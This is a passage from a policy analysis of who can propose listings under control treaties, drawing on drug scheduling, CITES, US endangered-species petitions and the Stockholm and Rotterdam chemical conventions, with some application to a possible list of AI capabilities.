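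Under a closed rule, the deciding state compares the proposal only with the present rule. The present rule is 3 away from the state's ideal, so the state will accept anything up to 6, which is also 3 away. (At exactly 6 it is indifferent and is assumed to vote yes.) A proposer whose ideal is 8 therefore proposes 6, and the state accepts. The deciding state still has its vote, but it is no better off than under the present rule.

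Under an open rule, a majority amends 6 to 3, and the proposer's draft makes no difference to the result.

The proposer can still decide whether there is a vote. Suppose the only actor able to propose has an ideal of 1. If it proposes anything, the others will amend the proposal to 3, which is 2 away from its ideal. If it proposes nothing, the rule remains at 0, which is 1 away. It therefore makes no proposal, as would any sole proposer with an ideal below 1.5. Later work on legislatures calls this gatekeeping, and its usual example is a committee that never sends a bill to the full chamber. A second proposer with an ideal of 4 would gain by making a proposal, and the result would move to 3.

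The outcome also depends on the voting threshold. If a listing needs two thirds of the votes, it has to satisfy a more lenient state. If that state's ideal is 2, it will accept nothing above 4, so the proposer at 8 gets 4 instead of 6. Under the anti-doping convention, an amendment stands unless two thirds of the parties object, so the deciding state is stricter. If its ideal were 4, the proposer would get the full 8.

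| Who can propose (ideal) | Rule | Deciding state's ideal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor (8) | Closed | 3 | 6 |
| One actor (8) | Open | 3 | 3 |
| One actor (1) | Closed | 3 | 1 |
| One actor (1) | Open | 3 | 0, because it stays silent |
| Two actors (1 and 4) | Open | 3 | 3 |
| One actor (8) | Closed, two-thirds vote | 2 | 4 |

The proposer can clearly matter even though states decide. But its power in the example comes from having no competitor, and extending the right of initiative creates competitors. Competition helps the deciding state even under a closed rule. If one actor proposes 6 and another proposes 4, the result is 4 whichever comes first, because the states prefer 4 and will replace 6 with it.

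Some states do lose when others gain the right to propose. A state with an ideal of 1 was content when no proposal was made. The second proposer leaves it worse off because it loses the chance to keep the subject away from a majority that wanted stricter controls. Its government may well describe this as a threat to states' control over the treaty, although other states are the ones outvoting it.

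Even where every party may propose additions, an item can remain unproposed because the evidence may be held by a few governments that all prefer to stay silent, as with the Novichok agents.

### Proposers who know more

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that everyone knows what is at stake. In treaties, the proposer often knows much more than the states that vote. This can be a reason to accept a closed rule, because an expert who expects governments to weaken every proposal has a motive to exaggerate the danger. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) concludes that a legislature facing a better-informed committee does best under a closed rule, but only if the legislature can commit in advance to how likely it is to veto each possible proposal. A body of 53 governments can hardly make that commitment.

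An informed proposer can also choose what to reveal. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who designs a test whose result the voter sees before deciding. The proposer does best by revealing nothing when the two sides want similar things, and by revealing only part of the truth when they are far enough apart. In the second case, being able to run a test increases the proposer's power over the agenda. A body that produces both the evidence and the proposal therefore has more influence than the worked example suggests. This is a particular worry with AI developers, who would often run the tests of their own models.

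Repeated proposals can give a sole proposer even more power. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), three rounds are enough for the agenda setter to get its favourite policy under any voting threshold up to two thirds. The drug commission needs 36 of 53 votes under two of its conventions, which is slightly more than two thirds, so by the same formula the setter would need four rounds. But for this result to hold, the setter must be able to divide benefits among the voters, so it can take from a few in each round while the rest agree. A listing normally puts the same duties on everyone. A proposer that could grant exemptions country by country would be closer to the model.

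### What the drug commission may change

The 1961 drug convention combines a closed rule on WHO's recommendations with a simple majority, which gives a proposer the most power in the example. This agenda power belongs to whoever writes the recommendation, and it makes little difference who started the review. Suppose a government asks for a new painkiller to go into Schedule II, the milder of the two main schedules, and WHO recommends Schedule I instead. The commission can then choose only between Schedule I and no listing, and the government cannot put Schedule II to a vote. If WHO recommends no change, as it did when Bolivia asked about coca leaf, the commission has nothing to vote on. A treaty could therefore let companies or scientists start reviews without giving them agenda power.

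The commission has much wider discretion under the 1971 convention, so WHO cannot limit it to accepting or rejecting a single proposal. But UNODC explains that the commission cannot base a decision on medical or scientific views other than WHO's, and may not act arbitrarily. Members that want to list a substance against WHO's advice therefore need economic, legal or similar grounds, as well as 36 yes votes. Under the 1961 convention, a few votes can be enough if most members abstain.

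### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that doctors can give with very little equipment, and in poor countries it is often the only one available. People also take it for its hallucinogenic effects. On 8 March 2014 China asked for it to be added to Schedule I, the strictest schedule of the 1971 convention. WHO's drug committee, which had already examined ketamine at three meetings, reviewed it again that June and advised against any international control. The committee's reason was that abuse did not seem to pose enough of a global health risk (UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2015).

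In January 2015 the commission's members disagreed about whether they could still list the drug and asked for legal advice. In the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015), the UN's lawyers answered that the members could, as long as they first considered all the factors in the treaty. WHO's findings cover only some of those factors, and only the commission or, on appeal, the Economic and Social Council can add a substance. The lawyers stressed that governments were free to disagree.

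Much of the lawyers' view was open to dispute. The UN's own 1976 commentary on the convention said that the commission "would not be authorized" to control a substance that WHO found to lack the dangerous properties described in the treaty. The lawyers also cited no case in which the commission had listed a substance against WHO's advice. When Spain proposed a group of substances in 1997 and WHO supported only two listings, the commission made those two and apparently did nothing about the rest. The Transnational Institute's *CND decision to schedule ketamine would undermine WHO treaty mandate* concluded that WHO's answer made the Chinese proposal invalid and ruled out a vote.

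The lawyers' reading seems the better one to me for ketamine at least.

The passage in the commentary concerns substances without dangerous properties, whereas WHO objected that ketamine abuse was not a big enough problem worldwide. A commentator in the O'Neill Institute's *Scheduling Ketamine under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971* opposed listing ketamine but agreed that WHO had no veto, partly because a veto would let an international organisation's staff override the votes of the treaty's parties. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) argues that the commission should either lose its broad discretion to reject WHO's advice or have to justify each rejection under explicit criteria. The second option looks more practical, since governments would keep the decision but would have to defend it.

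China's proposal had weak support. Jelsma (2015), in *The ketamine controversy, continued*, reports that more than 80 organisations endorsed a fact sheet against it and that several governments voiced concern. On 4 March 2015 China asked for Schedule IV, the mildest, instead, as the model predicts for a proposer that has asked for too much. If Schedule I were 10 on the scale in the example and Schedule IV were 3, the change would lower the minimum ideal a state needed to support China from 5 to 1.5.

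Even that was apparently not enough. When the commission met on 13 March, China asked it to postpone the matter, and the members agreed by consensus and requested more information from WHO. They did not vote on ketamine at that session, but they decided on other substances the same day, which allows a comparison.

| Substance | Who proposed the listing | WHO's advice | Decision on 13 March 2015 |
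|---|---|---|---|
| Mephedrone, a stimulant | United Kingdom | Schedule II | Listed by 47 votes to 0, with 1 abstention |
| Methylone, a stimulant | WHO | Schedule II | Listed by 49 votes to 1 |
| Ketamine | China | No control | Postponed by consensus |
| GBL and 1,4-butanediol, industrial chemicals that the body turns into the drug GHB | WHO | Schedule I | Refused by consensus |

States and WHO each made two proposals, and each had one succeed and one fail. Both successful proposals had WHO's support and threatened no important legal use. Makers of cars, electronics and medicines relied on GBL and 1,4-butanediol, and several governments said controls would damage industry unacceptably. Four cases prove little, but they suggest that under an open rule with a high threshold, who proposes matters less than the evidence and the economic stakes.

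The threshold would have made a vote on ketamine hard to win. Only 48 to 50 members took part in each recorded vote that day. With 50 present, 15 noes or abstentions would have defeated China's proposal. WHO's committee met again that November and gave the same advice, according to AVMA's *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine*.

### Cannabis under the closed rule

A better test of the closed rule came in December 2020, when the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted on a set of WHO recommendations about cannabis, most of which concerned the 1961 convention. The commission's *Implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2020) gives the votes.

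| WHO's recommendation under the 1961 convention | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV, for especially harmful drugs (they would stay in Schedule I) | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Add dronabinol (THC), the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, to Schedule I | 23 | 28 | 2 |
| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 |
| Exempt preparations that are mainly cannabidiol and contain at most 0.2 per cent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 |

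Only the first passed, and it would have fallen nine votes short of the 1971 convention's threshold. When the second was defeated, four related recommendations were also ruled out, because WHO or the commission had made them depend on its passing.

WHO had the strongest position the model allows and still lost three votes out of four, most likely because it did not behave like the proposer in the model, a school board that asks for the most that voters will accept. WHO's committee is supposed to recommend what the evidence supports, even if a majority will refuse it. Expert bodies may therefore use less agenda power than the rules give them. A company proposing a rule for its own market would probably use more of that power.

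The vote on cannabidiol, which is not psychoactive, shows that a closed rule can also frustrate the states that decide. In *CND* (2020), a statement explaining its votes, the United States accepted WHO's science but objected that the proposed footnote would in effect amend the treaty. Under an open rule, members could have tried to reword the footnote. That might not have saved it, since the United States also thought cannabidiol was already outside the treaty and needed no decision.

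### Uncertainty, bargaining and reputation

Unlike the proposer in the example, a real one has to guess how much the deciding state will accept, which usually makes it more cautious. Suppose the proposer at 8 thinks the deciding state's ideal is equally likely to be 2 or 3. If it asks for 6, it gets 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it ends up 5 away from its ideal on average. If it asks for 4, it is sure to succeed and ends up 4 away. It therefore asks for 4, and a state whose ideal is really 3 gets 4 instead of 6, which is much closer to what it wants.

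Romer and Rosenthal also left out coalitions and vote trading, which are a large part of diplomacy. China scaled back its ketamine proposal before the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs met. The cannabis recommendations reached Vienna in January 2019, and the commission's *Consideration of the notification from the World Health Organization concerning scheduling* (2020) records that members postponed the vote twice and discussed the recommendations in three closed meetings. Members also settled the voting procedure beforehand in informal talks, according to VNGOC (2020). Even under a closed rule, which prevents governments from changing the text, they can delay a vote or agree privately on how to cast it.

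The EU is not a party to the 1961 convention, but 12 of its members had votes in 2020. EU Monitor reproduces a text on authorising them to express a common position. Eleven voted to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, and Hungary voted against. If one of the eleven had also voted against, the result would have been a tie. Some of them might have voted the same way without coordination, but a bloc of that size can matter as much as a proposal's wording.

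The model assumes that a government loses nothing by voting no, but a government may be embarrassed to reject a public warning from a respected scientific body, especially if people are already dying. In the example, that embarrassment would raise the limit above 6 and strengthen an expert proposer. It is probably weaker when many governments refuse together, as they did over GBL. Proposers also have reputations to protect, and China may have preferred a postponement to a public defeat.

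States can also weaken a proposer without voting against its proposals. Hallam and colleagues report that WHO was so short of money that its drug committee, which should meet at least every second year, went six years without a regular meeting. WHO kept its right to propose listings throughout that time but had no committee meeting to review the substances.

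## Whether more proposers make lists faster and more complete

Each new proposer adds to the reviewers' work, and reviewers may already be short of money, as WHO's drug committee was. Allowing more proposers could fill gaps in a control list, or it could just lengthen the queue. The drug conventions offer too few cases to show which is more likely, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added nothing to their list for 22 years. Wildlife law offers thousands of cases under two very different rules. Only parties to CITES may propose species for its two main appendices, whereas anyone may ask the US government to list a species under the Endangered Species Act, and may sue if it doesn't answer in time.

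### Species missing from CITES

The parties to CITES regulate trade in about 39,000 species. They add species at conferences held about every three years, by consensus or a two-thirds vote. *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* (Challender, Cremona and colleagues, 2023) calls the way proposals reach these conferences "far from systematic". Most proposals come from countries where the species lives. Some governments work with conservation groups because they lack the money or scientists to write a proposal themselves. Other groups draft proposals on their own and then look for a party to submit them. Outsiders therefore already influence the agenda, but only for species that a government is willing to propose.

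Researchers need an independent list of species in danger to measure what this system misses. They mostly use the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose assessors rank species by extinction risk, based on measures such as population size and rate of decline. In a February 2019 paper in *Science*, Eyal Frank of the University of Chicago and David Wilcove of Princeton took species identified on the Red List as threatened at least partly by international trade and looked at how quickly CITES protection followed.

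According to the University of Chicago, 28 per cent of 958 species had no protection under CITES, and for 62 per cent, CITES lagged behind the Red List. The parties protected some of these species after waits of up to 19 years, and the rest were still waiting, the longest for 24 years. If the 62 per cent refers to all 958 species, about 590 had to wait, and a little under half of those still had no protection. The most threatened species fared no better than the others.

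For another 36 per cent, the CITES parties acted before IUCN's Red List assessors did. Governments may have had information that IUCN lacked, or IUCN may have been short of staff. Either way, an expert body can also be late, and if CITES had waited for IUCN, it would have protected more than 300 of these species later.

### Whether the Red List is a fair test

Two months later, Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues, several of whom worked for IUCN and one for the CITES Secretariat, responded in *Don't overlook CITES criteria*. They objected to treating the 271 unprotected species as a backlog, because the parties have their own biological and trade criteria for listing. A species can be close to extinction mainly because farmers are clearing its forest, with only a little foreign trade in it. It might belong on the Red List but fail the CITES criteria.

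Wilcove and Frank (2019), in *Criteria for CITES species protection*, replied that they wanted a near-automatic path from the Red List to a proposal, after which CITES would apply its own criteria. Frank and Wilcove (2022), in *Challender et al. (2021) misinterpret the recommendations regarding an IUCN-CITES interface*, went further and recommended that the secretariat as well as the parties use Red List data to propose species. CITES does not allow the secretariat to make proposals.

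They also argue that trade need not be the main threat to a species. The treaty's definition of Appendix I covers "species threatened with extinction which are or may be affected by trade". Governments that wait until trade is the main threat to a rare species may be too late to save it. *Accurate characterization of wildlife trade and policy instruments* (Challender, 2022) accepts that the Red List can inform CITES decisions and adds that people were already exploring a closer link between the two.

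The two sides disagree less than the tone of their letters suggests. The Red List is a poor guide to which species CITES should list, because it was built for another purpose and a trade ban may not help a species threatened mainly by habitat loss. It is a much better guide to which species the CITES parties should consider, and the right to propose a listing only ensures that they consider it.

Challender and colleagues (2023) examined the role of trade more carefully. They started with 38,245 species that the Red List classes as threatened or near threatened, and narrowed these to 21,745 whose entries contained signs of use or trade. Software sorted the simpler entries, and people read the other 12,395. A species counted as likely to be threatened by international trade if its entry contained evidence that use or trade threatened at least one population and that some of the trade crossed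 borders.

That left 2,211 species, of which 904, or 41 per cent, were not listed in CITES. IUCN classes 370 of the 904 as endangered or critically endangered. The total is very uncertain, since it would rise to 8,796 if every species with too little information turned out to be threatened by trade. Challender and colleagues also warn that trade may be only a minor threat to some of the 904, and that listing can do harm, for instance by prompting people to harvest a species faster. They judge that CITES performs "moderately well".

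Both studies show that the CITES list is probably incomplete, but they do not show that the states-only rule is the cause. Their counts do not separate species that no party proposed from species that the conference voted down, and a new proposer could help only the first group. Still, the pattern of the gaps hints that governments' preferences play a part. CITES covers all the corals in the 2023 set but omits 231 ray-finned fishes and many tropical timber trees. Famous animals attract sponsors and votes more easily than fish such as carp, and some governments may also want to protect a fishing or timber industry.

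The parties have closed some gaps without new proposers. At their November 2022 conference, they listed numerous sharks, including many that the study had flagged. They also told their scientific committees to consider how to inform parties about species that may need trade controls.

### How the American petition system works

The US Fish and Wildlife Service (the Service) decides which land and freshwater species to list as threatened or endangered. *Endless War or End This War?* (Jesup 2013), written by a government lawyer who worked on the resulting lawsuits, describes the procedure. The Service can propose a species itself, with no deadline for doing so. Anyone else can file a petition, which sets deadlines for the Service. It should decide within 90 days, if practicable, whether the petition contains substantial evidence. If it does, the Service has 12 months from the day it received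 the petition to decide whether the species qualifies. Once the Service proposes a listing, it normally has a year to make a final decision.

The Service can also answer that the species qualifies but more urgent cases come first. The species then joins a list of candidates, and the Service must review it every year. Congress added these deadlines in 1982, after listings almost stopped under the Reagan administration. In that administration's first year, the Service made final decisions on only two species.

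Critics say petitions pull the Service's biologists away from the species that most need help. *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (Biber and Brosi, *UCLA Law Review*, 2010) tests this claim by comparing listed species that outsiders had pressed for with those the Service chose itself. Biber and Brosi's further analysis in *Science* (2012) covers 913 species listed from 1986 on.

Brosi and Biber measured merit using scores that the Service assigns after listing a species. The scores reflect how threatened the species is, whether it is a full species or only a subspecies or local population, and whether protecting it conflicts with economic development. Brosi and Biber used the first scores published after each listing and checked the threat scores against a conservation organisation's data. Petitioners could not inflate the scores, since the Service assigned them.

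The table gives the results. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real difference.

| Species compared | Threat of extinction | Conflict with development |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioned or litigated, against the Service's own choices | Higher (p = 0.0005) | More common (p = 0.0012) |
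| Petitioned, against all not petitioned | No clear difference (p = 0.093) | More common (p < 0.0001) |
| Litigated, against all not litigated | Higher (p = 0.0027) | No clear difference (p = 0.19) |

The earlier article found no significant difference in threat. According to Biber's summary in the Legal Planet blog post *Petitions, agency expertise and dispersed information in environmental law* (2010), the only significant difference was that litigated species conflicted with development more often. The 2012 analysis found that pattern for petitioned species but not for litigated ones, so it is unclear whether petitions or lawsuits do more to bring up species that conflict with development. But in both analyses, the outsiders' species were at least as threatened as the Service's own.

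Biber attributes this to how scattered knowledge about rare species is. The country has a great many such species, and very few people know much about any one of them. A botanist who has visited the same valley for thirty years may know that a plant is disappearing long before anyone in Washington does.

### Motives and missing cases

Damien Schiff of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law group that opposes much environmental regulation, accepts that many species would go unprotected without petitions. But he argues in *Does "democracy" help the Endangered Species Act?* (2012) that petitions often lead to "pretextual listings", meant to stop a building project rather than save a species. Some of the data fit this claim. The species outsiders proposed were more often in conflict with development and more often subspecies, which critics regard as a sign of opportunism.

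However, among species in conflict with development, those chosen by outsiders were more threatened than those chosen by the Service (p = 0.046). Development destroys habitat, so these species are often in danger. In *A risky FWS proposal to limit ESA petitions* (Legal Planet, 2011), Biber argues that complaints about petitioners hijacking the Service's agenda would make sense only if the Service chose species better than petitioners did, which it did not.

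A more serious weakness is that the studies cover only species that the Service eventually listed. By then it had rejected the weak petitions, so the results apply only to petitions that passed expert review. Brosi and Biber looked for signs of bias and found that a larger share of petitioned species than of the Service's candidates were later listed. They could not test this difference statistically because the two sets of data came from different kinds of records. The studies therefore support letting outsiders propose species if experts then check the proposals, but they give little evidence of how much checking is needed.

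### Petitions by the hundred

The Service has had a backlog almost from the start. In 1975 the Smithsonian Institution, at the request of Congress, recommended more than 3,000 plants for consideration. The pressure grew again in 2007, just as the Service was catching up, when WildEarth Guardians filed two petitions, one covering 475 species and the other 206. In 2010 the Center for Biological Diversity filed a petition for 404 more.

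These petitions varied greatly in quality. WildEarth Guardians mostly referred the Service to an outside database, whereas the Center for Biological Diversity sent 1,145 pages of evidence. In the findings that Jesup cites, the Service judged that 96 of WildEarth Guardians' 681 species (14 per cent) deserved a full review, compared with 374 of the Center's 404 (93 per cent). A mass petition can thus be careful work, but careful petitions created more work for the Service, which then had to review each of the 374 species in full.

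The Service moved staff to the petitions because their deadlines were the easiest for courts to enforce, which left it less time to propose candidates that it already knew qualified for protection. Jesup observes that the two groups had kept the Service from listing the species they thought most urgent. He speaks for the government's side and so has reason to stress this, but a federal judge's figures from 2012 support him on the delay. More than 250 species were on the candidate list, and they had spent about 19 years there on average. Some species had gone extinct while waiting. The judge also blamed the government for not asking Congress for enough money.

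Lawsuits over missed deadlines became routine. Those filed in fiscal years 2005 to 2015 involved 1,441 species, according to *Environmental Litigation*, a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO. Most of the suits concerned late answers to petitions, and most were settled because nobody disputed that the Service had missed the deadline.

Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016) conclude in *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* that petitions and larger budgets both helped to move listings forward. Over 40 years the average species waited more than 12 years for a process that should take two, according to *Study* (2016), the Center for Biological Diversity's press release about the research. These long waits do not prove that petitions are counterproductive. The researchers also found that species subject to lawsuits aimed at forcing a proposed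 listing had already waited 4.19 years longer than species without lawsuits. Greenwald works for the Center, a frequent petitioner, so he is not neutral, though the finding about petitions is plausible.

*Too few, too late* (2022), by contrast, suggests that a large number of petitions slows the whole process. The median wait was 9.1 years in 2000–2009, when the Service received the most petitions (203 by the study's count), and 3.0 years in 2010–2020, when it received the fewest (26). But the Service also settled its largest lawsuits in 2011 and promised to clear its backlog, which probably explains part of the improvement.

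### Remedies for overload

In the 2011 settlement with WildEarth Guardians, the Service promised to decide on all 251 species then on its candidate list by the end of September 2016. It also promised to respond to petitions covering more than 600 species within about a year and a half. In return, the group agreed to file no deadline lawsuits until the end of March 2017 and to petition for no more than ten species a year. The Center for Biological Diversity accepted a looser deal that gave the Service more time if the Center sued too often.

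The settlements worked fairly well at first. By November 2012 the candidate list was down to 192 species, including new arrivals, and only one deadline lawsuit had come from anyone else. The distant deadlines also gave landowners and state governments time to protect a species and perhaps avoid a listing. But the backlog of petitions returned. In August 2016 the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Launched to Speed Endangered Species Act Protection for 417 Species* (2016) announced that the Service's answers on more than 417 species were overdue.

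Starting in fiscal year 2012, Congress capped spending on petitions at the Service's request, so that some money would remain for the Service's own priorities. Such a cap protects the work its experts choose, but petitions still arrive and the Service still misses the deadlines.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Revisions to the Regulations for Petitions* (2016) then changed what a petition must contain. Petitioners must supply their supporting sources, and the two agencies need not search for evidence that a petition leaves out. A petition that repeats one already decided generally needs new information. Each petition may cover only one species, so a group can no longer list hundreds of species in one document, though it can still file hundreds of separate petitions. Thirty days before filing, petitioners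 must also notify the states where the species lives. An earlier draft would have required them to coordinate with those states, but many commenters called that too burdensome.

One commenter suggested a filing fee to deter people from submitting hundreds of petitions. The agencies refused, saying that petitioners get no permit or other benefit for themselves. That reasoning would not apply to an AI developer whose proposal would also restrict its rivals.

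### Completeness and the power to refuse

The American list is far from complete, even with open petitions and forty years of lawsuits. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (2026) cites an estimate that at least ten times as many species are threatened with extinction as the law protects. Challender and colleagues found that CITES includes 59 per cent of the species that international trade probably threatens. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that CITES is the better system. They do suggest that once anyone can propose a species, the main constraint is too few reviewers rather than too few proposals.

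Proposers also depend on a government willing to decide. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports that nearly halfway through President Trump's second term, the Service had protected only three species, all because a court ordered it to. The average since 1973 is 34 a year. The Center has a stake in the figure because it is suing over the delays, but the count is simple.

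American petitioners have been able to force answers because a judge can order a federal agency to act. The largest difference under a treaty is that no court can order a conference of states to vote on a proposal, let alone approve it. A public right to petition under a treaty would therefore be weaker than the American one unless the treaty set its own deadlines, such as those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which silence counts as consent.

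### Differences between species and AI capabilities

Biber's explanation for the petitioners' success does not fit unreleased AI models, because few outsiders can test them. Once a model is on sale, and especially once anyone can download it, many researchers can test it for different things, and one of them might find a dangerous capability that no government had thought to look for. Public petitions would therefore mostly help with capabilities of models already in use.

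Listing delays harm wildlife, but delays of the same length would defeat the purpose of an AI list. Three years is both the usual gap between CITES conferences and the shortest median wait in the American data. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level, which would amount to a 27-fold drop over three years. A skill that only the richest companies could build when it was proposed for listing might be within reach of many others by the time the parties decided.

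Overload might be less of a problem, because a list of capabilities rather than models would have far fewer possible entries than the thousands of species the Service must choose among. But writing a petition used to take time and money, which discouraged people from filing weak ones, and AI systems can now draft a long document with little of either. Reviewers could no longer treat 1,145 pages as a sign of serious work. They would learn more from a test result they could repeat themselves.

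## Whether states can use the right they hold

Between 2005 and 2024, only seven of the Stockholm Convention's more than 180 parties used their right to propose a chemical. The table counts each chemical, or family of chemicals, once.

| Proposing party | Proposals | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 13 | Chlordecone, hexabromobiphenyl, octabromodiphenyl ether, pentachlorobenzene, short-chain chlorinated paraffins, endosulfan, hexachlorobutadiene, chlorinated naphthalenes, pentachlorophenol, dicofol, PFOA, methoxychlor, chlorpyrifos |
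| Norway | 5 | Pentabromodiphenyl ether, hexabromocyclododecane, decabromodiphenyl ether, PFHxS, Dechlorane Plus |
| Mexico | 3 | Lindane and two by-products of making it |
| Switzerland | 2 | UV-328, brominated dioxins and furans |
| Sweden | 1 | PFOS |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins |
| Canada | 1 | Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids |

European parties made 22 of the 26 proposals. Mexico was the only developing country to make any, and no party in Africa or Asia did. ChemRadar's *POPRC-22 of the Stockholm Convention to Focus on Brominated Flame Retardants* (2026) mentions two more proposals for the review committee's September 2026 meeting, but these are too few to change the pattern much.

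One explanation is that most governments can't write the scientific dossier, whereas the EU and Norway employ many people who can. But the count fits other explanations too. European governments tend to propose chemicals they have already restricted at home, so a listing adds little burden for them. And a government that expects the EU to propose a chemical has little reason to pay for a dossier of its own.

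The Rotterdam Convention helps to separate these explanations, because it obliges governments to send in evidence whether or not they care about a listing.

### Rotterdam's two routes

Under Article 5, the secretariat refers a chemical to the Chemical Review Committee once it has complete reports of national bans or severe restrictions from two of the treaty's seven regions. The committee checks whether each government acted to protect health or the environment and based its decision on a sound risk evaluation covering conditions of use in its own country. The committee also considers whether the reasons apply widely enough to justify a global listing. It can recommend a listing only if reports from two regions pass this review.

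There is no shortage of reports. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental treaties, describes a "landslide" of them before the committee's 2024 meeting, which many participants attributed to a new mechanism for checking that parties comply. The Rotterdam Convention's *Chemicals awaiting a matching notification of final regulatory action* counts over 200 complete notifications on unlisted chemicals that still need a match from a second region. (The number of chemicals may be lower, since two countries in one region can report the same one.)

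Article 6 is meant for countries that would struggle to meet these requirements. A developing country, or one with an economy in transition, may propose a pesticide formulation (a product of a particular type and strength) that is causing harm in its territory. It does not need to have banned the product, and it does not need a notification from a second region. According to the treaty text published by the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, it may use technical expertise "from any relevant source", and the secretariat must collect some of the information.

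The committee judges an Article 6 proposal by four criteria. Reliable evidence must link the harm to ordinary use of the product, and the incidents must be relevant to countries with a similar climate and farming. The committee also considers whether safe handling requires equipment that poorer countries lack, and whether the effects are significant relative to the amount of product used.

### The committee's 2025 meeting

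In September 2025 the committee's 21st meeting considered 35 notifications on 18 pesticides and three Article 6 proposals. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2025* (2025) records the outcomes.

| Who sent the notification | Accepted | Deferred | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chile | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 4 | 0 |
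| Mozambique | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All others, including Costa Rica, Switzerland, Türkiye and a group of seven African states | 0 | 0 | All |

Only one pesticide, methyl-parathion, moved towards a listing, because the committee accepted Brazil's notification and had accepted one from the EU at an earlier meeting. The other six accepted notifications still need a match from a second region. Under this two-region rule, an EU notification cannot lead to a listing without an accepted one from elsewhere. For example, the committee accepted the EU's notification on the insecticide thiodicarb in 2021, but Mozambique's failed in 2025, so thiodicarb stayed off the list.

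Most failures resulted from the requirement for a "risk evaluation". Negotiators had chosen that term over the stricter "risk assessment" so that countries without toxicology laboratories could take part. Many members look for both a hazard and evidence that people or wildlife are likely to be exposed to it. A country can show the hazard by citing WHO's classification of pesticides, but it needs evidence of exposure from its own territory, or "bridging information" showing that its conditions resemble those in a country that has studied the problem.

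Mozambique had surveyed its farmers in a project of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and found that many handled hazardous pesticides without protective equipment. The project then shortlisted some pesticides for closer study. But most of the nine that Mozambique reported were not on the shortlist, and for some there was no record of imports. Members could not tell whether farmers had used them. (Farmers may well have bought them across the border, which import data would miss.)

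Malaysia had found pesticide residues in food above its legal limits. Most members replied that such limits show whether farmers follow good practice, and that a harmful dose is usually far higher. Costa Rica had found breakdown products of the fungicide chlorothalonil in its groundwater, but critics objected that the threshold it used was for detecting them, not for judging harm.

Some of the failures had little to do with poverty. Governments had made decisions that suited them at home but did not produce the documentation the treaty requires. The EU's notification on fipronil failed because the insecticide's approval had expired without a risk evaluation. Bosnia and Herzegovina banned diazinon to align its law with the EU's, which is a sensible way for a small country to regulate pesticides but produces no national evidence.

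The responses to the committee's requests for more information are better evidence that capacity matters. The EU resubmitted its notification on dichlorvos with additional information, and the committee quickly accepted it. Uruguay never answered the secretariat's request about methomyl. Malaysia and Mozambique answered but had little to add when the committee returned to their six deferred notifications in September 2026. By then the bans were more than a decade old. "People moved on, and information was lost," according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 17 September 2026* (2026).

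A state that submits a thin dossier also faces well-prepared opponents. CropLife International and other industry associations attend the committee's meetings as observers, and in 2025 they argued against nearly all the disputed notifications from developing countries. The Pesticide Action Network's British branch usually argued the other side. Observers cannot vote, but a small ministry may have nobody there who can answer a toxicologist's objection.

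### Poisonings as evidence

The Rotterdam Convention's *Database of Severely Hazardous Pesticide Formulations* lists the proposals under Article 6, including one that Senegal made before the treaty took effect. Adding the results of later meetings brings the total to twelve proposals from seven countries.

| Proposed by | Year | Formulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 2001 | Seed powder of benomyl, carbofuran and thiram | Listed in 2004 |
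| Burkina Faso | 2010 | Liquid paraquat | Recommended by the committee; the conference has not agreed |
| Chad | 2012 | Fenthion spray | Listed in 2025 |
| Georgia | 2015 | Dimethoate | Not recommended |
| Colombia | 2015 | Carbofuran | Met the criteria, but the conference listed carbofuran as a whole in 2017 |
| Uruguay (two proposals) | 2017 | Paraquat; methyl-parathion | Incomplete, so the secretariat did not circulate them |
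| Georgia | 2017 | Lambda-cyhalothrin, in two forms | Not listed |
| Laos (four proposals) | 2022 | Cypermethrin, in two strengths; emamectin benzoate; methomyl | Set aside in 2024 and 2025 |

An Article 6 dossier can be short. Senegal's described ten men who treated or sowed peanut seeds by hand without protective equipment. Three of them died. Chad's described one technician who was spraying fenthion on the nests of grain-eating birds. He wore protective clothing but fell ill within an hour and later died.

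Listing fenthion nevertheless took Chad more than twelve years, most of them after it had submitted its dossier. The conference can list a product only by consensus, which it repeatedly failed to reach on fenthion. Burkina Faso documented 53 poisonings with paraquat and persuaded the committee, but still has no listing. The obstacle for both products was the need for consensus, so more proposers or better dossiers would not have helped much.

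The Lao proposals failed because their evidence was too weak. They reported headaches and skin irritation, which members did not consider significant compared with the effects in earlier cases. One of the products was not in its original container, so members could not be sure what the farmers had used. A Thai member pointed out that another product was legal in Thailand, where Lao farmers often shop. The committee asked Laos for more information and learned that there was none. The proposals did show how badly the reporting forms worked, and the committee began to revise the forms.

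### Help for poorer parties

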